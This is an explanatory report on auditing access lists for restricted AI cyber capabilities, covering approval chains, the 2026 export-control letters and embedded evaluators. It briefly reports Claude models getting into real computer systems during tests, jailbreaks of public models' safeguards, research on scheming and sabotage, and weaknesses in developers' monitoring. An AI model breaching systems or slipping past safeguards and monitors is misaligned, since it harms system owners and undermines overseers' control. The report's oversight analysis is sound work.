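# Auditing Who Has Access to Restricted AI Capabilities

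## What a restricted-access list is and what an audit of it must show

Some AI developers let only selected organisations and people use their most dangerous capabilities, chiefly in cyberattack and biology. A restricted capability may be a separate model or an ordinary model with fewer safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests). The access list is the developer's record of who may use the capability, for what purpose and on what conditions, and a party on the list is an approved party. An audit of the list checks, independently of the developer, that the parties who can actually use the capability are the ones the developer approved, and that they use it as agreed.

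The practice spread quickly in 2026. By November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all offering vetted security customers capabilities that their public models block, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026).

### Why a developer lets some people in

People who defend computer systems do much the same work as people who attack them. Both look for flaws and write exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw. Defenders often need an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". Someone planning to fix the vulnerabilities and someone planning to exploit them could make this request in the same words. A developer that refuses all such requests shuts out defenders, and one that grants them all also helps attackers.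 In February 2026 OpenAI therefore began a pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, that considers who is asking as well as what they ask for, and refuses less often when it has verified the user's identity and purpose.

Anthropic made a similar arrangement two months later, with a stronger model. On 7 April, it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, which has a reputation for security, for 27 years. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company's researchers were most concerned that the model could also turn such flaws into complete working attacks. Anthropic kept the model off general sale and gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation,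 and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

The case for giving anyone access rests on what those organisations did with it. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reported that by early June the model had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that Mozilla had fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. A total ban would have prevented most of these discoveries and fixes.

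The advantage is temporary, though. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months, and Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues that restriction "only buys time". If the wrong people get access early, defenders lose the head start that restriction was meant to give them. At least one group has already gained access to Mythos without permission, through one of Anthropic's vendors.

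A restricted capability is often closer to an account setting than to a separate model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, with safeguards in the public version that intervene on risky cyber and biology tasks. OpenAI does train separate cyber models, but much of the difference between these and its general models is also in which requests they will complete. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that on an internal test of advanced attack-related requests, the restricted GPT‑5.6‑Cyber completed 95.0%, while GPT‑5.6 Sol, the general model it was built on, completed 1.5%. An auditor therefore has to find out which accounts have which settings, and can't do this by counting who holds a copy of a model file.

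### From approval to use

Five links connect a developer's decision to what someone eventually does with the model.

Approval is the decision that a particular party may use the capability for a stated purpose. Entitlement is the setting, in the developer's or a cloud provider's system, that lets an account use it. The two are usually separate steps. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the guide for security teams who want reduced safeguards, warns that on most products approval does not turn access on. Anthropic issues a grant to the customer's organisation. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, an administrator at the customer then attaches the grant to a workspace, a compartment of the account with its own members, and adds the people who should have access. The customer's administrator, rather than the developer, therefore makes the final choice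 of who gets access.

The next link is the credential, which a person or program presents to use the entitlement. It may be a passkey on a laptop, an API key (a secret string that lets software call the model), or a token that expires within hours. The link after that is the actual user, human or software, and the last is what that user does with the model. The developer relies on its customers here too. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* allows a partner organisation to give access only to its internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, and requires the partner to track what those employees do.

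*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes graded access to AI systems, with developers able to trace every use of the most capable systems to an accountable party. In practice, this means following an output back to a user, a credential, an entitlement and finally a decision that someone made and recorded. If any of these links is missing, the use can't be traced any further.

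Each link can also fail on its own. A hypothetical power company has two accounts, and the developer approves its ten-person security team to use only the first to test the company's own control software.

1. Approval: the criteria call for proof of the team's experience, and a hurried reviewer passes the application without it. Everything afterwards goes exactly as the paperwork describes.
2. Entitlement: the developer's staff switch the capability on for both accounts. Nobody has used the second one yet.
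3. Credential: an API key with an intended life of seven days still works after three months. Only the engineer who created it has ever used it.
4. User: a member of the team lends her unlocked laptop to a contractor, who runs a perfectly proper test. The credential is valid, but the contractor is not on the team.
5. Use: another member, signed in correctly, points the model at a supplier's servers without asking the supplier.

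The access list has the same entry in all five cases: a power company, ten people, and the company's own software. Nobody has attacked anything in the first four, but an auditor should still report those four because a thief would get in through the same gaps.

### The four claims

An auditor needs statements that can turn out true or false. "Access is well controlled" will not do. For a restricted capability there are four:

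1. The developer approved every party that has access.
2. Every approval met the criteria in force at the time.
3. Access ended when approval ended.
4. Use stayed within the scope of the approval.

To test the first claim, an auditor has to start from the accounts and trace each one back to an approval. Confirming that each party on the access list has a working account does not test that claim, because an intruder will not be on the list.

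It also requires deciding what counts as having access. Some security companies are building Mythos into their own products, so that a hospital, for example, receives a suggested repair for its software but cannot type instructions to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) treats this as much less risky than direct access. That seems right, and it suggests that the access list should include the security company but not the hospital. But this holds only if the hospital has no way to steer the model, which an audit should test.

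For the second claim, the criteria must be specific enough to check, as some of Anthropic's are. A small testing firm that lacks the usual industry credentials can qualify for the programme's red-team tier (red-teaming is authorised mock attack) with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. An auditor can check the firm's file for each of these. Anthropic adds that matching the description does not guarantee approval, so the decision still involves some judgement. The auditor can therefore establish that the firms on the list met the criteria, but will find it harder to explain why another firm that met them is missing.

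An auditor can mostly check the third claim, that access ended when approval ended, by comparing two dates. But if the developer withdraws an approval at noon and a token issued at 11:55 runs for an hour, access lasts until 12:55 and the claim is strictly false. Unless the rules set a tolerance in advance, the developer and the auditor will end up arguing about whether such a short delay counts as a failure. A developer may also narrow an approval without ending it, as Anthropic reserves the right to do, and the auditor then makes the same comparison for the part that the developer withdrew.

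The fourth claim is the hardest to audit. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) makes broader access depend on stronger confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorisation. A developer's logs may provide some evidence of the user's identity and targets, but authorisation depends on an agreement between the customer and the target's owner. A log can record an attack on a server in full detail without showing whether the server's owner had asked for it. The developer, or the cloud companies that resell its models, hold most of the evidence for the first three claims, but the customer holds much of the evidence for the fourth, so the auditor's conclusions about it will probably be less certain.

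### How an auditor tests a claim

The basic vocabulary comes from financial auditing. Criteria are the standards the auditor measures against. They may come from the developer's published terms, a contract, or a government, as with the export-control letters of June 2026. Evidence is anything that would let a second auditor repeat the work and reach the same conclusion, such as an application file, a system setting, or a log entry. A control is a step put in place to prevent or catch a failure.

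An audit has to establish whether a control would achieve its purpose if it worked, and whether it did work throughout the audit period. Anthropic's cap on users shows the difference. At the programme's most permissive level, an organisation may have at most 25 users, and if it exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose the capability until the number comes down. Even if the cap never fails, it limits only how many people have access. An administrator can replace a team member with a friend and stay at 25, so the cap is badly designed for keeping out the wrong people. It is well designed for limiting numbers, but it could still fail in operation. If a software update disabled it for two weeks in August, an auditor who tested it only once, in December, would not detect the failure.

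Accountants already issue different reports for these two findings. A SOC 2 report covers how a service company handles security and related matters. The Type I version covers the design of the company's controls on a single date, and the Type II version also covers how they worked over a period of months. Anthropic accepts a Type II report as part of the evidence when a company's in-house red team applies for access. An audit of Anthropic's own list should also meet the Type II standard.

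An auditor can test a control by asking about it, inspecting records or redoing the check. For the user cap, asking means interviewing the engineer in charge. Inspecting means going through the records of every organisation that exceeded the limit and checking that access stopped. Redoing means setting up a test organisation, adding a twenty-sixth user and watching what happens. Asking is the weakest method, because people describe a system as they believe it works. Written assurances are often only another form of asking. When Anthropic has a red team's employer attest that it runs background checks, nobody has yet looked at a background check. Redoing gives the auditor first-hand knowledge, but only of the day of the test. The records are the only evidence for the rest of the year, so it matters a great deal whether they are complete.

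The number of cases an auditor should examine depends partly on how many faults a sample could miss. Suppose an auditor draws 60 approvals at random from a long list and finds no faults. If 5% of the list were faulty, the chance of this result would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the auditor can be roughly 95% confident that the true fault rate is below 5%. That might be good enough for travel expenses, but a list of 2,000 parties could still contain nearly 100 bad ones, and a single one could do serious damage. The auditor should therefore check the whole list when a computer can do the comparison, such as matching accounts to approvals, and sample only when a person has to do the work, such as reading application files.

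### Questions that belong to someone else

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is about outside assessment of a company's safety and security practices as a whole. An access audit is a narrow part of that assessment, and it is easy to read too much into a clean result.

Other people, not the auditors, test whether the capability is dangerous. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos Preview through simulated attacks and found it a step up from earlier models (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*), and the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on how large the step was. The word "access" causes some confusion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) grades levels of access by how far an outside tester may look inside a model, which has nothing to do with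 which customers may use it.

The auditor also does not decide whether the developer chose the right parties. That choice is worth a lot of money. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, and Just Security describes European allies asking why a private American company should make decisions that affect their national security so heavily. If the criteria favoured a developer's best customers, a list made up entirely of those customers would pass the audit, although it would be fair to complain about the criteria.

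The last exclusion is the most uncomfortable because all four claims could be true even if a member of the public had obtained some of the restricted capability without an approval, an entitlement or a place on any list. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model behind different safeguards, so someone could do this by getting around Fable's safeguards.

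## Settle which rules the developer is held to

To check that every approval met the criteria in force at the time, an auditor first has to find out what those criteria were. The criteria for Claude Mythos 5, the restricted model that Anthropic released in June 2026, changed three times in under three weeks.

Criteria can come from a government list, a licence, a statute, a safety framework (the document in which a developer explains how it will manage catastrophic risks) or the developer's own published terms. A government list is the easiest to audit, because a name is either on it or not, but a bare list gives no reasons for the names. A licence normally specifies the recipient, item, purpose and conditions, and export officials can later visit the recipient to check. Statutes and safety frameworks tend to be general. The developer's terms are usually the most detailed, but the developer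 can rewrite them. Anthropic's terms, for example, require a small red-team firm to have two certified testers. Several of these sources may apply at once. If the law and the developer's terms conflict, the developer must follow the law. Otherwise, it must satisfy both.

### The June 2026 letters

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, Anthropic needed a Commerce Department licence before it gave any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, the public version with more safeguards. The rule applied worldwide, including to foreign nationals inside the United States and among Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

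Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon had warned that users could jailbreak the models (get around their safeguards). Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) cites a senior official who blamed the restriction on Anthropic's reaction to such concerns. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique it had seen found only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

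*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter named only these two models, and access to the older Mythos Preview continued. The shutdown was much easier to audit than the rule behind it. Any customer's use of either model after the switch-off would have been evidence that the shutdown had failed, regardless of the customer's nationality. An auditor can test a rule only if someone collects the information it depends on, and testing this one would have required reliable records of each user's nationality.

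Two weeks later Lutnick partly reversed the order. In a letter of 26 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in the letter's Annex A, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Annex A covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

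An auditor examining that month would need a record like this one:

| From | Rule for Mythos 5 | Rule for Fable 5 | Customers with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 12 June | Anthropic's terms | Anthropic's terms | Approved parties for Mythos 5, the public for Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Licence for any foreign person | Licence for any foreign person | None, once Anthropic had switched both models off |
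| 26 June | As before, but no licence for Annex A parties and their foreign employees | Licence for any foreign person | Annex A parties for Mythos 5, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| 30 June | Anthropic's terms | Anthropic's terms | Access to both models returned on 1 July |

The last column does not follow from the two before it. Under the letter's wording, an American citizen in Chicago who got past Anthropic's shutdown and used Fable 5 on 15 June would have needed no licence, so Anthropic would not have broken the government's rule. An audit report should make clear whether it tested the shutdown or compliance with the government's rule.

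Small differences in wording can also change who is covered. Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national", but the regulations behind it exclude lawful permanent residents. A Canadian engineer with a green card is therefore not a foreign person under the rule, despite being a foreign national in ordinary speech. The exemption of 26 June covered the foreign "employees" of Annex A parties. On a plain reading, it did not cover a listed bank's Indian contractors, even if they had the same laptops and logins as its staff. An auditor should get the issuing agency to settle such points in writing before testing any accounts.

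### Whether using a model over the internet is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that it needs a licence for an item because of an unacceptable risk that a foreign military-intelligence service will end up with it. BIS can send this notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, to a single company in confidence. That makes it quick to use but gives other developers no rule to read.

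Both provisions concern exports, and the main objection is that someone who types a prompt and reads the reply has not received an export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The government can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that nothing is released to ordinary users, because they never see the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its design or its code.

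Commerce could answer that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to reverse-engineering a finished program to recover its source code. Reverse engineering is also possible, though slow, and the regulations still exclude finished programs from deemed exports.

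The scope of the order is a separate problem, because Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, while Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign person in the world. Three days after the letter, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) nevertheless judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He has also suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if someone needs them to develop an item the regulations cover. But Lutnick's letter controlled the models as a whole and identified no such items.

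The objection looks strong for ordinary customers but weaker for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since even the Harvard Law Review essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release. A court could uphold the rule for those employees and strike it down for customers.

No court had ruled on the order by the time the controls ended. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate it. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) summarises the company's arguments that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute. The suit was still pending when the government lifted the controls a week after it was filed, which left little for the court to vacate.

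Congress could settle the question instead. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled items. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee. The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, shows no Senate vote. The bill lapses unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not have this power yet. Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) gives that reading some support by acknowledging that the existing statute does not explicitly address remote access. This is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write down a power that an agency already claims.

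Anthropic had to obey the letter while it was in force, so the letter belongs among the criteria for those weeks, with a note that its legality was in dispute. An auditor does not have to settle that dispute, but would be wise to report the facts separately from the legal conclusion. If a court later struck the order down, a finding that 40 accounts still worked after the shutdown would remain valid, even though a finding that Anthropic had "exported without a licence" would not.

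### The executive order and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the first letter, President Trump had signed an executive order with gentler terms. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to select those partners. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute authorizing it, and the order invokes none.

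The order is a poor source of criteria. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* says the threshold for a covered model depends on the classified test, so a developer may have to ask the government whether its own model qualifies. It also notes that the order does not define "trusted partners".

Officials completed the framework in early August and discussed it with company executives, but did not publish it. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts American models that anyone can download. People familiar with the framework told him that developers and the White House might disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means.

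The framework was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not determine: which models it covers, who has access to the framework itself, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An auditor who found the UK's AI Security Institute on an American developer's access list would need the framework to tell whether that was a breach.

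It can even be unclear who approved a party. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a "small group of trusted partners" and told the government who they were. Semafor called these partners government-approved. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) cited two people who said the administration had begun to dictate which companies got access to the latest models, but a White House official denied giving approvals for companies' releases. By then the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, on 8 July.

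An official who was told a company's name did not necessarily approve it, so the auditor should ask both OpenAI and the government for their correspondence about OpenAI's partners. If the government chose the partners, the auditor needs the government's decision. If OpenAI chose them and passed on the names, the reasons should be in OpenAI's files. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of export controls makes the framework voluntary in name only. That may well be true, but an auditor still needs a document to measure against, and pressure often doesn't produce one.

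### What the statutes add

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires a developer to keep an access list or to have an outsider audit one. The EU comes closest, through the code of practice that accompanies its AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security lists restricting a model to vetted users as one possible safeguard, and it generally calls for independent evaluators to help test the riskiest models. Those evaluators examine the model's dangers rather than its customers. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* stresses that the code is not binding, although following it is a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act.

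California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must describe how they protect unreleased model weights and how they use outside assessors, but do not have to hire an auditor. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar and also does not require an audit. A draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would add independent audits of frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

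SB 53 can still matter to an access audit, because it turns some of a developer's promises into legal duties. For example, if a developer writes in its safety framework that only vetted organisations will get a restricted capability, California's attorney general can seek a penalty when the developer breaks that promise or makes a materially false statement about keeping it. The same promise on a product help page would not be a legal duty under SB 53. An auditor should therefore note where each promise appears as well as what it covers.

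### Turning "trusted partner" into testable statements

ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work outside ordinary financial audits, requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors with the same evidence would reach much the same answer. "Trusted partner" is not a reliable criterion, because two honest people could read the same company's file and disagree about whether to trust it.

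A drafter can start from the purpose of the phrase. Under the executive order, trusted partners are meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and Anthropic described the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 as ones that operate and defend that infrastructure. Semafor reports that officials also worried about partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. "Too closely linked" might mean Chinese shareholders, Chinese equipment in the network or a joint venture in Shanghai, and a company could be acceptable on one of these measures but not another.

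A regulator could replace "trusted partner" with statements like these, in which the numbers are only illustrations:

1. The partner is a company or public body established in the United States, and its file contains its registration number or founding law.
2. It operates infrastructure in a sector on a published list, or has a current contract to defend an organisation that does.
3. No person, company or government from a listed country owns 10% or more of it, directly or through other companies.
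4. A named official approved it in writing before its first use of the model, and recorded the evidence for statements 1 to 3.
5. Only its employees, and contractors whom the approval names, use the model.
6. They use it only on systems that the partner owns or has written permission to test.
7. The approval lasts 12 months, and access stops within an hour of its expiry or withdrawal.

Each statement points to evidence that an auditor can check. The best way to find the remaining gaps is to try the statements on awkward, invented cases before the audit starts. For example, an Ohio security firm might protect three water utilities and have sold 12% of its shares to a fund in Singapore. If Singapore is not a listed country, the firm seems to pass. But a Chinese state company might own a third of the fund. Multiplying the stakes gives that company about 4% of the security firm, which is under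 the limit. If the rule counts the whole holding of any fund in which a listed party has a large stake, the figure is 12% and the firm fails. Statement 3 has to specify which method applies before the question comes up in a dispute over a real firm.

A precise ownership rule will sometimes give the wrong result. It passes a company with a 9.9% Chinese shareholder, even if everyone who knows the company is uneasy about it, and fails a hospital with an 11% one for no good reason. The regulator can let a named official make exceptions, with written reasons. The auditor can then count the exceptions, read the reasons and check whether similar applicants got similar treatment, which would be impossible if the official kept no record.

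### When the list or the criteria are secret

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what criteria he would use to restore access or grant a licence and who in the administration would decide, and they wanted answers by 26 June. That day Lutnick sent Anthropic the letter with Annex A, declaring that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. The passages reporters quoted give no criteria for getting on the list.

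An auditor with Annex A but no criteria could compare Anthropic's accounts with the listed names to determine whether only those institutions had access to Mythos 5 between 26 and 30 June, but not whether they were trusted partners in any sense beyond being on the list. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives early access to the Republican National Committee and not to its Democratic counterpart. Comparing accounts with names would not reveal this favoritism if the Republican committee were on the list.

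The auditor should get the list directly from the Commerce Department. If Anthropic supplies it, someone at the company could have added a name, and checking Anthropic's accounts against that copy would not reveal the addition. Since Lutnick could change the list at any time, the auditor also needs every version and the hour each took effect. Otherwise, if Commerce removed a party on Monday and Anthropic disconnected it on Tuesday, the auditor could not tell that Anthropic was late.

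If the auditor can see neither the list nor the criteria, it can check only the developer's own records. These may show that every account had an internal approval and that access stopped when the developer decided it should. The auditor should then issue what accountants call a disclaimer, declining to give an opinion on whether the approvals met the government's rules. Readers should not take the disclaimer as evidence that the developer broke the rules or that it followed them.

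Keeping the criteria secret from the public is a smaller problem than keeping them secret from the auditor. An auditor with the necessary clearance can test everything and write a report for the few people allowed to see the criteria. Everyone else then has to rely on the auditor's word that the criteria were sensible. *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, published by the IT auditors' association ISACA, says outsiders could hardly tell whether Anthropic or the government was right in the June dispute.

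Much of this secrecy looks unnecessary. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials reviewing new models keep their hacking tests classified but publish a simpler screen that developers can use to find out whether they face review. The government could similarly publish the criteria for partners and withhold their names. Withholding the names makes sense because a thief could use them to decide whose credentials to steal. The case for hiding the criteria is weaker. An impostor could learn from them what to fake, but if they require a contract with a water utility, for example, the impostor still has to produce one, and an auditor can call the utility to check.

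## Appoint an auditor with enough access and independence

After settling the criteria, the regulator or the developer has to appoint an auditor to check the developer's records against them. Government inspectors, commercial firms, nonprofit evaluators and the developer's own internal auditors could all do this, but each has weaknesses.

| Auditor | Powers | Expertise | Conflicts of interest | Handling a secret list |
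|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspector | Can demand records where a statute allows it | Strong on licences and investigations, uneven on AI | The government may have chosen the approved parties or be one of them | Can hold security clearances and see classified criteria |
| Accounting or security firm paid by the developer | Only those in its contract | Strong on matching records and testing controls | Wants repeat business, and may want the model too | Used to confidential client files |
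| Nonprofit evaluator | Only those the developer agrees to | Strong on what models can do, with less practice in checking accounts | Needs the developer's goodwill, and its staff may have friends there | Usually has less money for security |
| Internal audit | Those the company's board grants | Knows the systems best | Works for the company it audits | The list never leaves the building |

Only the government can force a developer to hand over evidence. US export rules already require companies to keep records of controlled transactions for five years and to produce them on request. If Lutnick's letters were lawful, Commerce Department inspectors could have demanded Anthropic's records for those weeks in June, but they would have been checking access against a list their own department had issued. Governments also use restricted models. Annex A included US agencies, and the UK's AI Security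 Institute tested Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A government inspector should come from an office that neither picks the approved parties nor uses the model, such as an inspector general's office.

A commercial firm has the best skills for most of the work, because matching accounts to approvals is a lot like matching payments to invoices. But a firm that wants its contract renewed has a reason to overlook faults. Security companies also badly want access to models like Mythos, so one with an application pending has a reason not to criticize the people deciding it. Accountants may not own shares in a company they audit, and an equivalent rule here would exclude any firm that is on the access list or has applied to join it.

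The consulting company Accenture could face a milder version of this conflict. In September it agreed to evaluate Anthropic's models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so some of its clients could be on an access list. Anthropic acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding system. A regulator could create one by collecting a fee from every developer and hiring the auditors itself.

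A nonprofit auditor can refuse a developer's money but still depend on the developer in other ways. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. It took no payment from Anthropic for its latest assessment there, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and notes that an accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

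METR's published work partly answers the first charge. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR accepted the claim only because of evidence from elsewhere. This does not answer the charge about authority. If Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, it could do so after a harsh report.

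Internal auditors can check every day, but they may share the company's blind spots. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Its own staff found the gap, but they did so while preparing material for an outsider. An internal team is well placed to compare accounts with approvals daily, as long as an outside auditor repeats some of the comparisons.

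### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company equipment and office space and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR publishes its own findings, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

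Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates the team's independence, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

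Neither company has announced that its assessors will check its access list. At Anthropic, the role could plausibly include this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a September essay that embedded evaluators would verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments", and a promise to give Mythos only to vetted organisations sounds like such a commitment. So far, though, METR's published work at Anthropic has been about the models, the systems that monitor them and the pace of research. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. These organisations are well suited to judging whether a model is dangerous, but checking whether a security firm's business registration is genuine takes different skills.

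If Anthropic extended METR's role to the access list, redacting customer data would need care, because almost all the evidence would be customer data. Removing customers' names would do little harm, since the public could still learn that, say, 12 accounts had no approval. But if Anthropic could also remove the number, METR would have little left to publish.

The terms of a particular assessment can also be looser than those the company announces. Three weeks after Anthropic described its narrow categories, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had been free to redact any non-public information from it and had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR began that work in August, so an older agreement may explain the difference. A House of Commons committee later asked Anthropic about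 the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

### How withheld evidence changed METR's judgement

Anthropic keeps a fuller version of its risk reports than the one it publishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the fuller version of the August 2026 report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It contained examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards.

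A reader of the public version could have reached the same conclusion while trusting the monitoring too much. That mistake would start to matter once the developer had a more capable model and had to rely on its monitoring.

The same report had a similar gap in its section on automated research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. After seeing the private version and other internal data, METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models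 might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

A developer could describe its access list in the same accurate but incomplete way. It might announce that it had reviewed every applicant without mentioning that reviewers had waived a requirement for 30 of them. An auditor who saw only the developer's summary would not learn about the waivers recorded in its files.

### How much assurance to ask for

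Two auditors can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing*, from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference visible. They apply to AI systems and companies in general, but an auditor could adapt them to an access list:

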